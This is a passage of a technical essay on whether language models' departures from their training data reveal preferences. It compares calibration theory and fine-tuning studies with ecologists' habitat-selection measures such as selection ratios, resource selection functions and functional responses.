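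The departure criterion must apply to unlikely topics, such as engineering in the story example, so a result about confidence in the top class does not fully cover it. But Nakkiran and colleagues also prove the equivalence for other families of reweightings. One can choose a family that multiplies the probability of every engineering story by the same factor, whatever the prompt. The slope of the loss at zero is then the average probability the model gives to engineering minus the actual share of engineering stories in the text. If no factor lowers the loss, the two are equal. A base model with the tilt in the story example would have a loss 0.23 nats higher on each prompt like that one, and adjusting this single factor would remove the excess.

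Training should therefore remove tilts that are large, common and simple. Small ones can survive because they barely increase the loss. For predictions with two outcomes, Błasiok and colleagues prove that the loss reduction available from adjusting a model's probabilities lies between 2e² and 4e, where e is a smoothed version of the calibration error. An error of 0.1 guarantees an available reduction of at least 0.02 nats, close to the 0.023 in the example, but an error of 0.01 guarantees only 0.0002. Tilts toward rare words add even less to the loss. If a model doubles the frequency of a word normally used once in 10,000 tokens, its loss rises by about 0.00003 nats per token. A base model could easily keep using some adjective slightly too often, and a small error may grow in long conversations, where the model reads its own output.

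### What is proved and what is conjectured

For any model and any data, the model is calibrated exactly when no reweighting would improve it. This does not establish that real training produces such a model. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that no easily learned reweighting would improve a base model. In partial support, they cite a theorem that applies when small networks can express the reweightings. Roughly, it shows that those reweightings cannot improve the best network of a slightly larger size, but ordinary training may not find that network. Błasiok and his co-authors had earlier conjectured that training would find these improvements, though they called the idea informal and speculative.

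The argument has a further gap because models write one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, a model has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, and doing this correctly requires an estimate of how likely each possible start is to lead to "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do the reweighting if these estimates are available, but not that training will produce the circuit. The argument therefore applies best to features the model can predict from the start, such as the topic of a story, and less to the final number in a long calculation. It also requires prompts that resemble the pretraining text. The calibration experiments in the same paper mostly fit these predictions.

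Image classifiers provide independent evidence that networks tend to match proportions. In *Distributional Generalization* (2020), Nakkiran and Bansal labeled 30% of cats as objects, then trained a network to separate animals from objects until it reproduced every training label. The best policy for new images would be to call every cat an animal, but the network called roughly 30% of new cats objects. The mislabeling had little effect on other animals. Another network, AlexNet, classified only 56.5% of images correctly among 1,000 categories. Terriers made up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet classified 20.9% of dogs as terriers, though it was often wrong about which ones.

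The commenter in the 2023 exchange also asked how this pattern, called distributional generalization, differed from minimizing logarithmic loss. It differs because these experiments concern single final labels, not probabilities. In the earlier example, always answering A is the most accurate policy, but networks trained to zero error choose A about 60% of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal found the same behavior in decision trees and other methods that don't use this kind of loss.

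They conjecture that such a classifier reproduces the right proportions for every feature it could learn to recognize, but they have proved this only for a very simple method that copies the label of the nearest training example. The later paper describes its message in similar terms but calls the exact relation between the two unclear. The conjecture is also discouraging for anyone looking for preferences, because the network that called cats objects was accurately reproducing an error in its data.

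If the assumption about training is roughly right, it is surprising for a base model to have a simple tilt away from its training data that is large enough to worsen its predictions, and the tilt needs an explanation. In a fine-tuned model, the tilt is often easy to explain, because training by reward no longer penalizes every departure from the text and may reward some. The tilt is then evidence that something other than prediction shaped the model, but this is not enough to show that the model has a preference.

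### Four repairs

The objection is much weaker if the criterion counts only departures that are large, hold across prompts, involve few features and recur in separate training runs. Each condition excludes some errors that merely reflect imperfect learning, but none works well alone.

The size of a departure is the least reliable criterion, because a log ratio can be enormous when the probabilities are tiny. If the reference gives a string a probability of 10⁻¹² and the model gives it 10⁻¹⁰, the departure is 4.6 nats, although in practice neither will ever produce the string. Models' estimates are also least accurate at such low probabilities. A better measure is the resulting increase in average loss, which accounts for how often the feature occurs.

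Requiring a departure to be consistent across prompts removes most noise, provided the researcher does not check too many features. If a researcher checks 1,000 features on ten prompts, and chance alone decides the direction of each departure, about two features will still depart in the same direction on all ten. Any feature found by such a search therefore has to show the same departure on new prompts.

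The demand for few features excludes no model unless something limits what counts as a feature. Without a limit, "strings this model overrates" would count, and every model has a perfectly consistent tilt toward that feature. Nakkiran and Bansal offer a usable limit. They call a feature distinguishable if the same kind of network, given the same number of examples labeled with that feature, learns to recognize it accurately in new cases. Being about engineering would presumably meet this condition, while being on an arbitrary list of overrated strings would not. The limit also fits the theorem, since training should correct a model most thoroughly on features it can recognize.

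Looking only at what separate training runs agree on removes accidents of the random starting point and, if each run has its own sample of text, accidents of sampling. As a baseline for agreement, Nakkiran and Bansal also conjecture that two networks trained separately to zero error should agree with each other on new cases about as often as each agrees with the truth. In the 60/40 example, two models that answer in proportion agree 52% of the time, and each is right 52% of the time. If both gave A 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time, but each would be right only 56% of the time. Agreement well above accuracy therefore suggests a shared lean.

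### A shared bias that passes

Models can share a lean simply because they learn in the same way. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, describe a mechanism that could produce one. They found that models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia), with up to 405 billion parameters, store the overall frequencies of tokens along a single direction in their final layer. A model's probability for the next token can then be split into two factors:

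probability of token ∝ (frequency of token)ᵃ × (fit with the context)

The exponent a measures how strongly the model relies on plain frequency. It is small after "In the Louvre, we can find the" and larger after "In this world, we can find the". It falls over the course of a coherent article but stays high if the tokens are shuffled. When Liu and colleagues spliced two articles together, it jumped at the join and then fell again. In the Pythia models, whose intermediate versions are public, the frequency direction was absent at the start of training and appeared within the first few thousand steps.

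The first factor is a tilt toward common tokens, because frequencyᵃ equals exp(a × log frequency). This tilt is not necessarily a departure from the data, since a good predictor should rely on frequencies when the context is vague, and Liu and colleagues do not show that the exponent is too high. But suppose that the exponent is too high by 0.1 in every model of a certain design whenever the context is vague. If one token were 100 times as common as another, the ratio of their predicted probabilities would then be about 1.6 times too high. That departure would satisfy all four repairs, because it would be large enough to measure, consistent over vague prompts, describable by one feature and present in every run.

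A defender could accept the result and say that these models prefer common words. It seems better to call this a habit of estimation, because it weakens as the model gets more information. A preference for common words would have no reason to fade just because the context had become clearer. A further check would be to add information to the prompt and see whether the tilt, measured in log odds, shrinks. This would not catch everything, because a tilt inherited from filtered data could remain constant however much information the prompt contained.

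The excess probability that a model gave to broken sentences is an observed example of the same difficulty. Nobody would say that the model wanted to write badly, yet the excess held over 15 million test sequences, can be described in one word ("broken"), and remained after training on 30 million sentences. LeBrun and colleagues looked for it in only one trained model, so they did not test whether separate training runs would agree.

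### Blocking the favored outcome

The strictest version of the criterion also requires the model to compensate when something blocks the favored outcome. The frequency bias should fail this test. Suppose that after a vague opening the reference gives "the" a probability of 0.4, "a" 0.3 and all rarer words together 0.3, and that the bias multiplies these by 2, 1.5 and 1. After rescaling, the model's probabilities are about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. If someone bans "the", the reference divides its probability equally between "a" and the rarer words, while the model gives "a" 60%. The model's odds of "a" against the rarer words were already 3 to 2 before the ban, so the 60% is not evidence of compensation, though a careless researcher could read it that way. As in the story example, compensation would show as a change in those odds that the reference does not share.

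The same reasoning excludes a tilt that comes from filtering the data, since filtering also doesn't change the proportions of what remains. It applies to characters in stories too. A kidnapper who can't get cash may ask for diamonds, and a good predictor will write that he does, but the reference will contain the same substitution.

A ban is itself an unusual piece of text, which makes the result harder to interpret. The exponent that Liu and colleagues measured rises when the context stops being informative, as it did at the join between two articles. A strange instruction could have the same effect. Common words would then gain a larger share of the remaining probability, and this would look like compensation. A researcher can control for this with an equally strange ban on something unrelated. If the favored feature rises as much under that ban, the oddness of the prompt explains the rise.

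With that control, compensation separates preferences from learning errors better than any of the four repairs. It also excludes much that the looser versions of the criterion would count. If reward training makes a model overuse an adjective, but the model simply leaves it out when a user forbids it, the overuse does not count as a preference under the strict version, even if it is large and appears in every run.

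## Use compared with availability in studies of animals

Ecologists had to separate preference from opportunity long before language models existed. A duck that spends half its day on the coast may like the coast, or it may live somewhere with little other habitat. Field biologists therefore compare an animal's use of a habitat with the habitat's availability, meaning how much of it the animal could have used. Availability corresponds to the reference distribution, and the ecologists' measures are the same as the departure and the tilt.

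In a 1980 paper in *Ecology*, Douglas Johnson separated three terms that biologists had used loosely. Usage is how much of a habitat or food an animal uses in a given period. Selection is the process of choosing it, and usage is selective when it is out of proportion to availability. Preference is the likelihood that the animal would choose something if all the options were equally available. *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat‐selection modeling* (Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues, 2021) still defines preference this way. By these definitions, people who use the departure criterion are measuring selection and calling it preference.

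Douglas Johnson also arranged selection in nested orders. A species occupies a geographic range, and an individual settles on a home range within it. The individual uses some habitats in that home range more than others, and within each habitat it picks particular spots or food items. The choice at each order limits what is available at the next.

### From the selection ratio to the tilt

Suppose that marsh covers 10% of a duck's range and contains 40% of the duck's recorded positions. With U for the share of use and A for the share of availability, the usual measures give:

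| Measure | Formula | Marsh | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio | U / A | 4 | 1 |
| Log selection ratio | log(U / A) | 1.39 | 0 |
| Log odds ratio | log[U/(1 − U)] − log[A/(1 − A)] | 1.79 | 0 |
| Jacobs' index | (U − A) / (U + A − 2UA) | 0.71 | 0 |

These are the numbers for the engineering stories, which had a probability of 0.10 under the reference and 0.40 under the model. The log selection ratio is the departure of the whole category, and the log odds ratio is λ. Jacobs' index, which runs from −1 to 1, contains the same information as λ. It equals (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), where θ is the odds ratio. Here θ is 6, so the index is 5/7.

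Most current studies fit a resource selection function, which can handle many habitat features at once. Northrup and colleagues write the distribution of used places as the distribution of available places multiplied by a weight and rescaled:

used density(x) = available density(x) × exp(βx) / Z

Here x describes the place, β is the strength of selection for that feature, and Z makes the total equal 1. This β is unrelated to the one that sets the penalty in training by reward. If x is 1 in marsh and 0 elsewhere, the duck's exp(β) is 6 and β is 1.79, the same as λ. The resource selection function is therefore a tilt, and ecologists have decades of experience with the problems that arise when using one.

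To estimate β, analysts usually label the animal's recorded positions 1, label random points from the available area 0, and run a logistic regression. Some random points inevitably fall on places the animal used. Northrup and colleagues explain that this overlap does not spoil the method, contrary to what critics once thought, because the coefficients approach those of the selection function as the number of random points grows. The same procedure would work on text, with samples from the model labeled 1 and samples from the reference labeled 0.

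In *Relative Selection Strength*, Avgar, Lele and colleagues (2017) recommend reporting how many times more strongly an animal selects one place than another. Under the exponential form, this ratio is exp(β × the difference in x), and Z cancels. They warn that the same ratio can describe differences of unequal importance. Selection probabilities of 0.90 and 0.18 give a relative strength of 5, and so do 0.005 and 0.001, though the first difference matters far more.

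Data can also contradict the assumption of an exponential form. Avgar and colleagues compared 5,686 positions of female elk in Colorado during the hunting season with 13,652 random points near off-highway roads. In the exponential model, each additional kilometer from a road raised selection by 53% in the poorest habitat. A logistic model fitted considerably better, and its coefficients imply that the first kilometer raised selection by only about 4% in the poorest habitat but more than doubled it in middling habitat. A researcher who fits an exponential tilt to a language model should therefore also try another functional form before relying much on the coefficient.

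### Ducks, owls and condors

*Movements, Home-Range Size and Habitat Selection of Mallards during Autumn Migration* (Bengtsson, Avril and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of 40 wild mallards on the Swedish island of Öland. Each duck carried a GPS device that recorded its position every 15 minutes. Some kept returning to the baited trap where the team had caught them, so the researchers excluded ducks whose movements the bait could explain. They kept 16, with an average of 24 days of data each. They counted all the habitat inside the outline of a duck's recorded positions as available to that duck.

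The ducks spent 42% of their time on the coast, but so much coast was available that its selection ratio was only 1.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 2.19. They spent 3% of their time in maize fields, which had a ratio of 2.95. The small wetlands on the island's limestone steppe had a ratio of 30.

Ponds had the highest ratio, at 144. The interval ran from −8 to 296, which includes 1 and also impossible negative values. Bengtsson and colleagues describe a strong preference for ponds and steppe wetlands "in all ducks", but in their own figures ten of the 16 ducks spent no time in ponds, to the nearest percent. Two ducks that roosted on ponds by day account for most of the average. A language model's average departure toward engineering could likewise come from two prompts out of 16, so the criterion requires the departure to hold across many prompts.

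A habitat can also be heavily used and weakly selected. Sunde, Thorup and colleagues (2014), in *Weather Conditions Drive Dynamic Habitat Selection in a Generalist Predator*, radio-tracked 27 little owls in Danish farmland and treated the land between 20 and 800 meters from the nest as available. Cultivated fields were the owls' main hunting ground but the habitat they selected least. They made up 76% of the available land and 54% of the owls' use, a ratio of use to availability of 0.71. Gardens and buildings made up 2.9% of the land and 25% of the use, a ratio of 8.6.

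The weather explained more of the owls' use of these two habitats than availability did. Earthworms are easiest to catch at the soil surface at about 0 to 9°C, and the owls used the fields most at around those temperatures. In frosty periods they turned to gardens and buildings and ate mainly house mice. An owl whose interest in food stays constant can therefore appear to prefer fields on one night and buildings on another.

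Rivers, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Resource Selection by the California Condor (Gymnogyps californianus) Relative to Terrestrial-Based Habitats*, had far more data, with hourly positions from 74 condors between 2003 and 2010. They calculated a monthly log selection ratio for each habitat in each bird's home range. Condors selected coastal dunes and sparse vegetation, where they can spot carcasses and take off easily, and avoided shrubland and evergreen forest. Surprisingly, they did not strongly select grassland, which earlier writers had described as an important foraging ground.

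### Deciding what was available

Rivers and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that condors select grassland at a broader scale than the study examined. Suppose grassland covers 10% of a region, 60% of a condor's home range, and 60% of the places the condor uses. The ratio of use to availability is 1 within the home range, which looks like indifference, but 6 relative to the whole region. The natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.79, which is the sum of 1.79 for where the bird settled and 0 for the places it used within its home range.

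Departures in text add up in the same way. A model could choose engineering as a story topic four times as often as people do and then write those stories exactly as people would. Someone who compared only the model's engineering stories with people's engineering stories would find no departure.

Douglas Johnson had warned that findings of preference depend critically on what the researcher decides to call available, often somewhat arbitrarily. If the analyst of the mallards doubled the study area by adding open sea that the ducks never visited, the availability of every other habitat would halve and its selection ratio would double, even though the ducks used the same places as before. Comparisons among those habitats would stay the same. Nearly four decades later, Avgar and colleagues still called identifying what is available a major unresolved problem.

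Step selection analysis improves on simpler comparisons of use with availability, and it resembles next-token prediction. The researcher compares each movement with other movements the animal could have made from the same starting point, so a place 20 kilometers away doesn't count as available for the next 15 minutes. Conditioning on the text so far limits what counts as available to a language model in the same way, because a word that would be absurd at that point in the sentence has almost no probability under the reference distribution.

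The ratio also depends on the choice of categories. Bengtsson and colleagues found a ratio of 30 for wetlands and 1.49 for the coast, but 1.90 when they pooled all the wet habitats. In the same way, a broad feature such as "technical subjects" could hide a strong departure toward engineering.

Because shares must add up to 1, a change in one habitat's share changes all the others. Aebischer and colleagues (1993) note that an animal's avoidance of one habitat will almost always produce an apparent preference for other types. The story example has the reverse problem. Sport and family both have a ratio of 0.67, which looks like avoidance, though the tilt acted only on engineering. Comparing the other options with each other avoids this problem. Sport is half as common as family under both the reference and the model, so the tilt did not change their relative frequency.

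### When the ratio changes with availability

An animal's selection ratio for a habitat often changes with how much of that habitat is available. A deer might rest in forest for half the day and feed in meadows for the other half, wherever it lives. Its selection ratio for forest would be 5 where forest covers 10% of the range, 1 at 50%, and 0.56 at 90%. The deer's routine is the same in all three places, but an analyst would report strong preference in the first, indifference in the second and avoidance in the third.

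Ecologists call such a change a functional response. *Holling meets habitat selection* (2021) credits Mysterud and Ims with showing, more than 20 years earlier, that use varies non-linearly with availability. It notes that later studies of large herbivores confirmed this finding.

In their owl study, Sunde and colleagues plotted the log odds of use against the log odds of availability. A slope of 1 means that the odds of use are the odds of availability multiplied by the same factor everywhere, as they would be with a constant tilt, and a slope of 0 means that use does not depend on availability. The slope was 1.04 for pastures, but only 0.49 for gardens and buildings and 0.36 for cultivated fields. The owls therefore selected gardens more strongly where gardens were scarce. Dividing the day between resting and feeding can't explain this, because the researchers tried to include only foraging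 owls. They suggest that feeding opportunities came and went too quickly for their habitat map to capture, as when a farmer plowed a field and the owls gathered on it.

A language model might behave like the pastures or like the gardens. In the story example, engineering would rise from 2% to about 11% of wedding stories under a constant tilt, but to about 22% with a slope of 0.49. A researcher who had assumed a constant tilt might see the prediction fail and reject the preference, even though the model favored engineering more than expected. It would be better to estimate the slope from many prompts than to assume that it is 1.

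A wildfire in Idaho provided a test with a much larger change in availability. Stevens, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of large‐scale disturbance on animal space use*, tracked female sage-grouse at two sites from 2015 to 2020. The fire burned more than 40,000 hectares of one site in 2018, and the other served as a control. Where the available land averaged less than 15% sagebrush cover, the cover around nests still averaged more than 25%. Where the land had more than 25% cover, the cover around nests was close to the land's average. The birds seem to have looked for a certain amount of cover rather than a fixed multiple of the average available.

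As sagebrush grew scarce, the grouse sought out what remained, so the odds of finding a nest in dense cover did not fall in proportion to the availability of that cover. This resembles the compensation that the strictest version of the criterion requires. The evidence is weaker than the number of birds suggests, because the nest analysis had only nine combinations of site and year. Selection functions fitted to data from before the fire also predicted the birds' use of the burned landscape poorly. A tilt estimated on ordinary prompts could predict a language model's choices on unusual prompts just as poorly.

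Stevens and colleagues also found that the direction reversed for some features. For example, the grouse nested in taller perennial grass than average where grass was short, and in shorter grass than average where it was tall. An animal that wants a moderate amount of something will do this, and a chat model might do the same by adding a joke to dry material and removing a few from comic material. The departure criterion tests for movement in one direction, so it would miss such a preference unless the feature were redefined as closeness to the moderate amount.

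However, the ratio can change even when behavior does not, because availability is its denominator, as with the imaginary deer. Stevens and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Beyer and others for this point, and they therefore analyzed use as well as the ratio. The equivalent for a language model is to report Q and P separately, along with the departure.

### Competitors, predators and wind

Even when the ratio of use to availability is measured well, it can reflect something other than liking, because other animals may already occupy the best places. In the standard theory, the Ideal Free Distribution, animals settle wherever they expect to do best given how crowded each habitat is, until none could expect to do better by moving. Sullivan and Franco (2017), in *Changes in habitat associations during range expansion*, describe how a spreading species may take up poorer habitats only after the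 better ones have filled, so a bird may be in a poor habitat because it arrived late.

Predators can keep an animal from staying long in a good place. The mallards often stayed in maize fields for 30 minutes or less, mostly at dawn and dusk. Bengtsson and colleagues think the most likely reason is the risk from predators, and that the ducks may have filled up quickly and left for safer ground. The share of time in maize would then understate how much the ducks wanted it. All the ducks were in their first year and had probably never seen maize before, so they may have followed older birds to it.

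Condors are too heavy to flap their wings over long distances, so they depend on rising air. In one ecological region, each additional kilometer of height reached by warm air currents was associated with a ninefold increase in the selection ratio, but in another it was associated with a fall of about two thirds. The physical need to soar is presumably the same in both regions, but its effect on which land the condors use depends on the rest of the landscape.

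An animal may also seek a habitat for one purpose and avoid it for another. Sullivan and Franco watched common waxbills, small finches that people introduced to Portugal, and recorded whether the birds were feeding or sheltering. Jacobs' index for rough grass was 0.35 for feeding and −0.70 for shelter, which means the odds of use were about 2.1 and 0.18 times those expected from availability. A single index for both purposes would have been misleading. A language model's departures from its training data could differ as much between fiction and practical advice, so it makes sense to measure them separately for each kind of task.

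### Equal offers and rising prices

Douglas Johnson's definition of preference suggests an experiment that avoids the problem of estimating availability, because the researcher controls what is available. The researcher offers an animal two options in equal amounts and at equal distance, swaps their sides to cancel any habit of favoring one side, and counts the choices over many trials.

Field data can't always replace such a trial. If the owls' odds multiplier for gardens were constant, it would be about 11, and gardens covering half the land would receive 92% of the use. If the slope of 0.49 instead held up to that level of cover, they would receive only about 65%. No owl in the study lived in a landscape with close to that much garden, so we can't tell from the data which figure is right.

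Choice trials have limits too. They rank the options but do not show how much the animal cares, since a hen could choose one floor over another 90% of the time and be nearly as well off with either. It may also be choosing the less bad of two things it would rather avoid. (Researchers have put paired choices to language models as well, and the same limits apply.)

Consumer-demand tests measure how strong a preference is by making animals work for access to a resource. A hen may have to peck a key, or a mink may have to push through a weighted door, and the experimenter gradually increases the work required. Suppose a hen must peck 10 times for each visit to a dust bath or a box of novel objects, and it visits each 20 times a day. When a visit takes 40 pecks, it still visits the dust bath 18 times a day but visits the box only 5 times. Economists summarize this kind of response with elasticity,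 which here is the change in the log of the number of visits divided by the change in the log of the pecks required per visit. It is about −0.08 for the dust bath and −1 for the box. At 10 pecks per visit the hen used both equally, so a comparison of use with availability would have found no difference between them.

If the hen can stay as long as it likes, it may make fewer, longer visits when each one takes more work, so experimenters fix the length of a visit. Another dust bath in the pen that the hen could use without working would make demand look weaker than it is. Many experimenters also measure how hard a hungry animal works for food under the same conditions, which gives them a scale for the other results.

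A proper version of this test is difficult to build for a language model, because it is unclear what the model would have to give up. Writing a thousand tokens doesn't tire it. One possibility is success at a task. The experimenter could write a prompt that lets the model bring in engineering only by giving a worse answer, and then make the answer progressively worse. If the model kept bringing in engineering as the loss grew, and the reference model did not under the same prompts, the departure would look much less like an idle habit. Training that rewards success gives some reason to count a worse answer as a loss for the model, but nobody has shown that this loss matters to a model as effort matters to a hen.

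Rarity in the reference is a weaker substitute. Under a constant tilt with a factor of 6, engineering gets 40% of the stories when its reference probability is one in ten, but only 0.6% when it is one in a thousand. With a slope of 0, it would get 40% in both cases. The slope works somewhat like an elasticity with the sign reversed, though an animal has to spend time searching for what is rare, while rarity puts no burden on a language model.

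### From land to text

Language models are in some respects much easier to study than animals. Bengtsson and colleagues needed about 2,000 positions per duck to estimate how each duck divided its time, whereas a researcher can read a model's next-token probabilities directly. The researcher can also run the same prompt a thousand times from the same starting point, or change what the prompt makes likely, while an ecologist may have to wait for an event such as a fire to change the available habitat.

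The analogy is weakest in how availability is measured. Ecologists' maps of available habitat also contain errors, and if a map omits a pond, a duck on that pond would be recorded as using some other habitat. But ponds exist whether or not a duck visits them, so someone can go out and count them. Most prompts have no existing set of texts to count, so the "available" text has to be estimated, usually with another language model. If that model underestimates the probability of rare wording, any more accurate model will seem to favor rare wording.

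Proportional use also means different things for animals and language models. A duck that uses every habitat in proportion to its area behaves as if habitat made no difference to it, whereas a base model that matches its reference has learned its task. Crowding has no obvious counterpart in text, because one model's use of a word doesn't leave less of it for other models.

The largest difference is that biologists already know that ducks have preferences. Tumbleweeds pile up against fences, which cover a minute share of the prairie, so their selection ratio for fences must be enormous, yet nobody concludes that tumbleweeds prefer fences. Biologists draw that kind of conclusion about ducks because ducks get hungry, learn, flee from foxes and descend from ducks that chose well. Northrup and colleagues therefore read strong selection as a sign that animals *perceived* a habitat as better for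 their survival and reproduction. Biologists need the ratio only to find out what ducks prefer. With a language model, departure from the training data is being used to show both that the model has preferences and what they are.

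## Calibration measured before and after fine-tuning

Most prompts have no existing set of texts to count, but factual questions come with an answer key. A researcher can use the key to check a model's calibration without a second model as the reference, which makes calibration convenient for detecting changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's probabilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early before-and-after comparison, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Before training on human ratings, the probability GPT-4 gave an option closely matched how often options with that probability were right. Afterwards the match was much worse. Both versions did equally well on average on the report's multiple-choice exams, so the training seems to have changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

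Few developers have published such charts since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the newer evidence comes from models that anyone can download.

### Confidence in free text

On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to one letter. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, with five solved examples in the prompt. For mathematics, they extracted the final answer from each response. For other questions, they had a second language model reduce each response to a short answer and group the answers that meant the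 same thing. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer matches the answer key.

The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across levels of confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident on half of the questions and gets 70% of those right. On the other half, it is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.10. Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version of this measure.

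Fifty samples give a rough estimate of a model's confidence. If a model has ten equally likely answers, its true confidence is 10%, but its most common answer will usually make up at least eight of the 50 samples, or 16%. This inflates the measured confidence of models that spread their answers but hardly affects models that repeat themselves, so it would hide some of the difference between an unsure base model and an overconfident fine-tuned one.

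Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that models may give very different distributions of answers to paraphrases of the same question. When they spread their samples over several paraphrases, the model's uncertainty better predicted which answers were wrong. Fifty samples from a single prompt measure the model's confidence about that wording, which may differ from its confidence about the fact.

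### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their four datasets covered grade-school mathematics, mathematics mostly at competition level, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. They asked for answers in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning.

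Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the fine-tuned versions were not, and they were typically overconfident. The Qwen3 models had these calibration errors on the competition-level problems:

| Model | Base, immediate answer | Base, step by step | Fine-tuned, immediate answer | Fine-tuned, step by step |
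|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018, 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941, 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017, 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947, 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030, 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951, 0.504 | 0.154 |

Where a cell has two figures, the first is for short answers and the second for full sentences.

An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so an error of 0.95 means the model was wrong at least 95% of the time and nearly always gave the same wrong answer in all its samples for a question. The answer format may explain part of this. Qwen models in particular sometimes reasoned at length when asked for one word, and the researchers discarded those responses, so the remaining ones may be unusual. But the base models also had to answer hard problems without working through them first, and their confidence stayed within about 0.03 of their accuracy.

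The same limit complicates comparisons between models. A model that is right 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 0.05, however concentrated its answers are. Its calibration error could be far smaller than a weaker model's even if fine-tuning had concentrated both models' answers to the same degree.

### Imitation and preference pairs

Most fine-tuned models have gone through several kinds of training, so comparing them with their base models doesn't show which kind worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained by imitation, and a version further trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The last was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because pretraining and imitation both use the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes miscalibration,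 and the training on pairs does not.

That method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) traces the overconfidence to its loss function. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ(β[s(y₁) − s(y₂)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and s is the departure from the starting model. DPO thus directly trains the model to depart further toward one answer than toward the other. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 when the two departures are equal, 0.31 when they differ by 10 nats, and 0.05 when they differ by 30. If every rater prefers y₁, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

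Even if only 60% of raters prefer y₁, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4.1 nats, which changes the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of about 58. By contrast, training the model to imitate answers that were 60% y₁ and 40% y₂ would teach it to write them in those proportions.

Imitation training can also worsen calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports results on part of a multilingual exam after imitation training on the Alpaca instruction set. Mistral-7B's calibration error rose only from 0.044 to 0.074, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.216 to 0.439. One possible reason is that cross-entropy favors calibration on text like the fine-tuning data, and the exam was different. Training Llama toward slightly blurred targets, which discourage extreme certainty, reduced its error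 to as little as 0.120. Nakkiran and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 conference paper that instruction tuning in general breaks calibration, whereas an earlier version named only reinforcement learning.

### Rewards for right answers

Training on problems with checkable answers shows more directly how rewarding correct answers affects a model. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an already fine-tuned model, on such problems. Its average confidence, measured from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

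The model's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and its overall calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But at the confidence levels where it was overconfident, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.312 to 0.362. Whether the model lost calibration therefore depends on which measure is used.

Other results are also mixed. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, gave three models a similar reward for right answers to factual questions, and each model's average error changed by at most about 0.013. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the models' confidence became a steadily worse indicator of which answers were right as accuracy improved. The rise in confidence has a clear explanation, but its effect on the total error varies with the starting model and how much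 the model learns.

The 60/40 example explains the rise. The model that answers in proportion is calibrated, because its confidence in A matches how often A is right. The model that always answers A earns more reward, but it is 100% confident in A, so its calibration error is 0.40. Yu and colleagues add that every wrong answer earns zero whether or not it agrees with the model's other wrong answers, so the reward does not discourage a model from repeating one mistake.

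### Whether overconfidence is a preference

This explanation doesn't depend on what A is. If B were right 60% of the time, the same reward would produce a model that always answers B. Ma and colleagues prove that a model can earn the full reward by always writing the same right response. Their claim that every optimal model does this is too strong, because a model that alternates between two right proofs earns just as much. The corrected result supports the present argument better, because it means that the reward depends only on whether a response is right.

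Developers can even choose the direction of a model's calibration error. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes rewards that depend on both correctness and confidence. Some favor overconfidence and others favor underconfidence, and the trained models tended to err in the direction their reward favored.

Overconfidence can pass even all four repairs to the criterion, and one could still call it a preference for being right, or for the model's own best guess. But the answer the model already considered most likely is a strange object for a preference, because it changes with the question, from Paris on one to 12 on the next.

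Adjusting a model's temperature can help separate this kind of departure from one that concerns a particular subject. A temperature above 1 flattens a model's probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the base model to choose one temperature for all questions, without an answer key. Where the base and fine-tuned models agreed on an answer, the method mainly matched the fine-tuned model's confidence to the base model's. Where they disagreed, it gave more weight to matching how stable each model's answer was through its later layers. The calibration error fell from 10.8% to 2.9% for the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma-3-27B.

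If a single temperature can remove most of the calibration error, most of the overconfidence is probably a uniform sharpening. A temperature could not undo a preference for a topic like the one in the story example, where family was six times as likely as engineering under the reference but the model made the two equally likely. They would stay equal at every temperature. A researcher could therefore fit a temperature first and look for preferences in the departures that remain. A low calibration error would not rule out such departures, for example a lean toward option B, because it concerns only the top answer and averages over questions.

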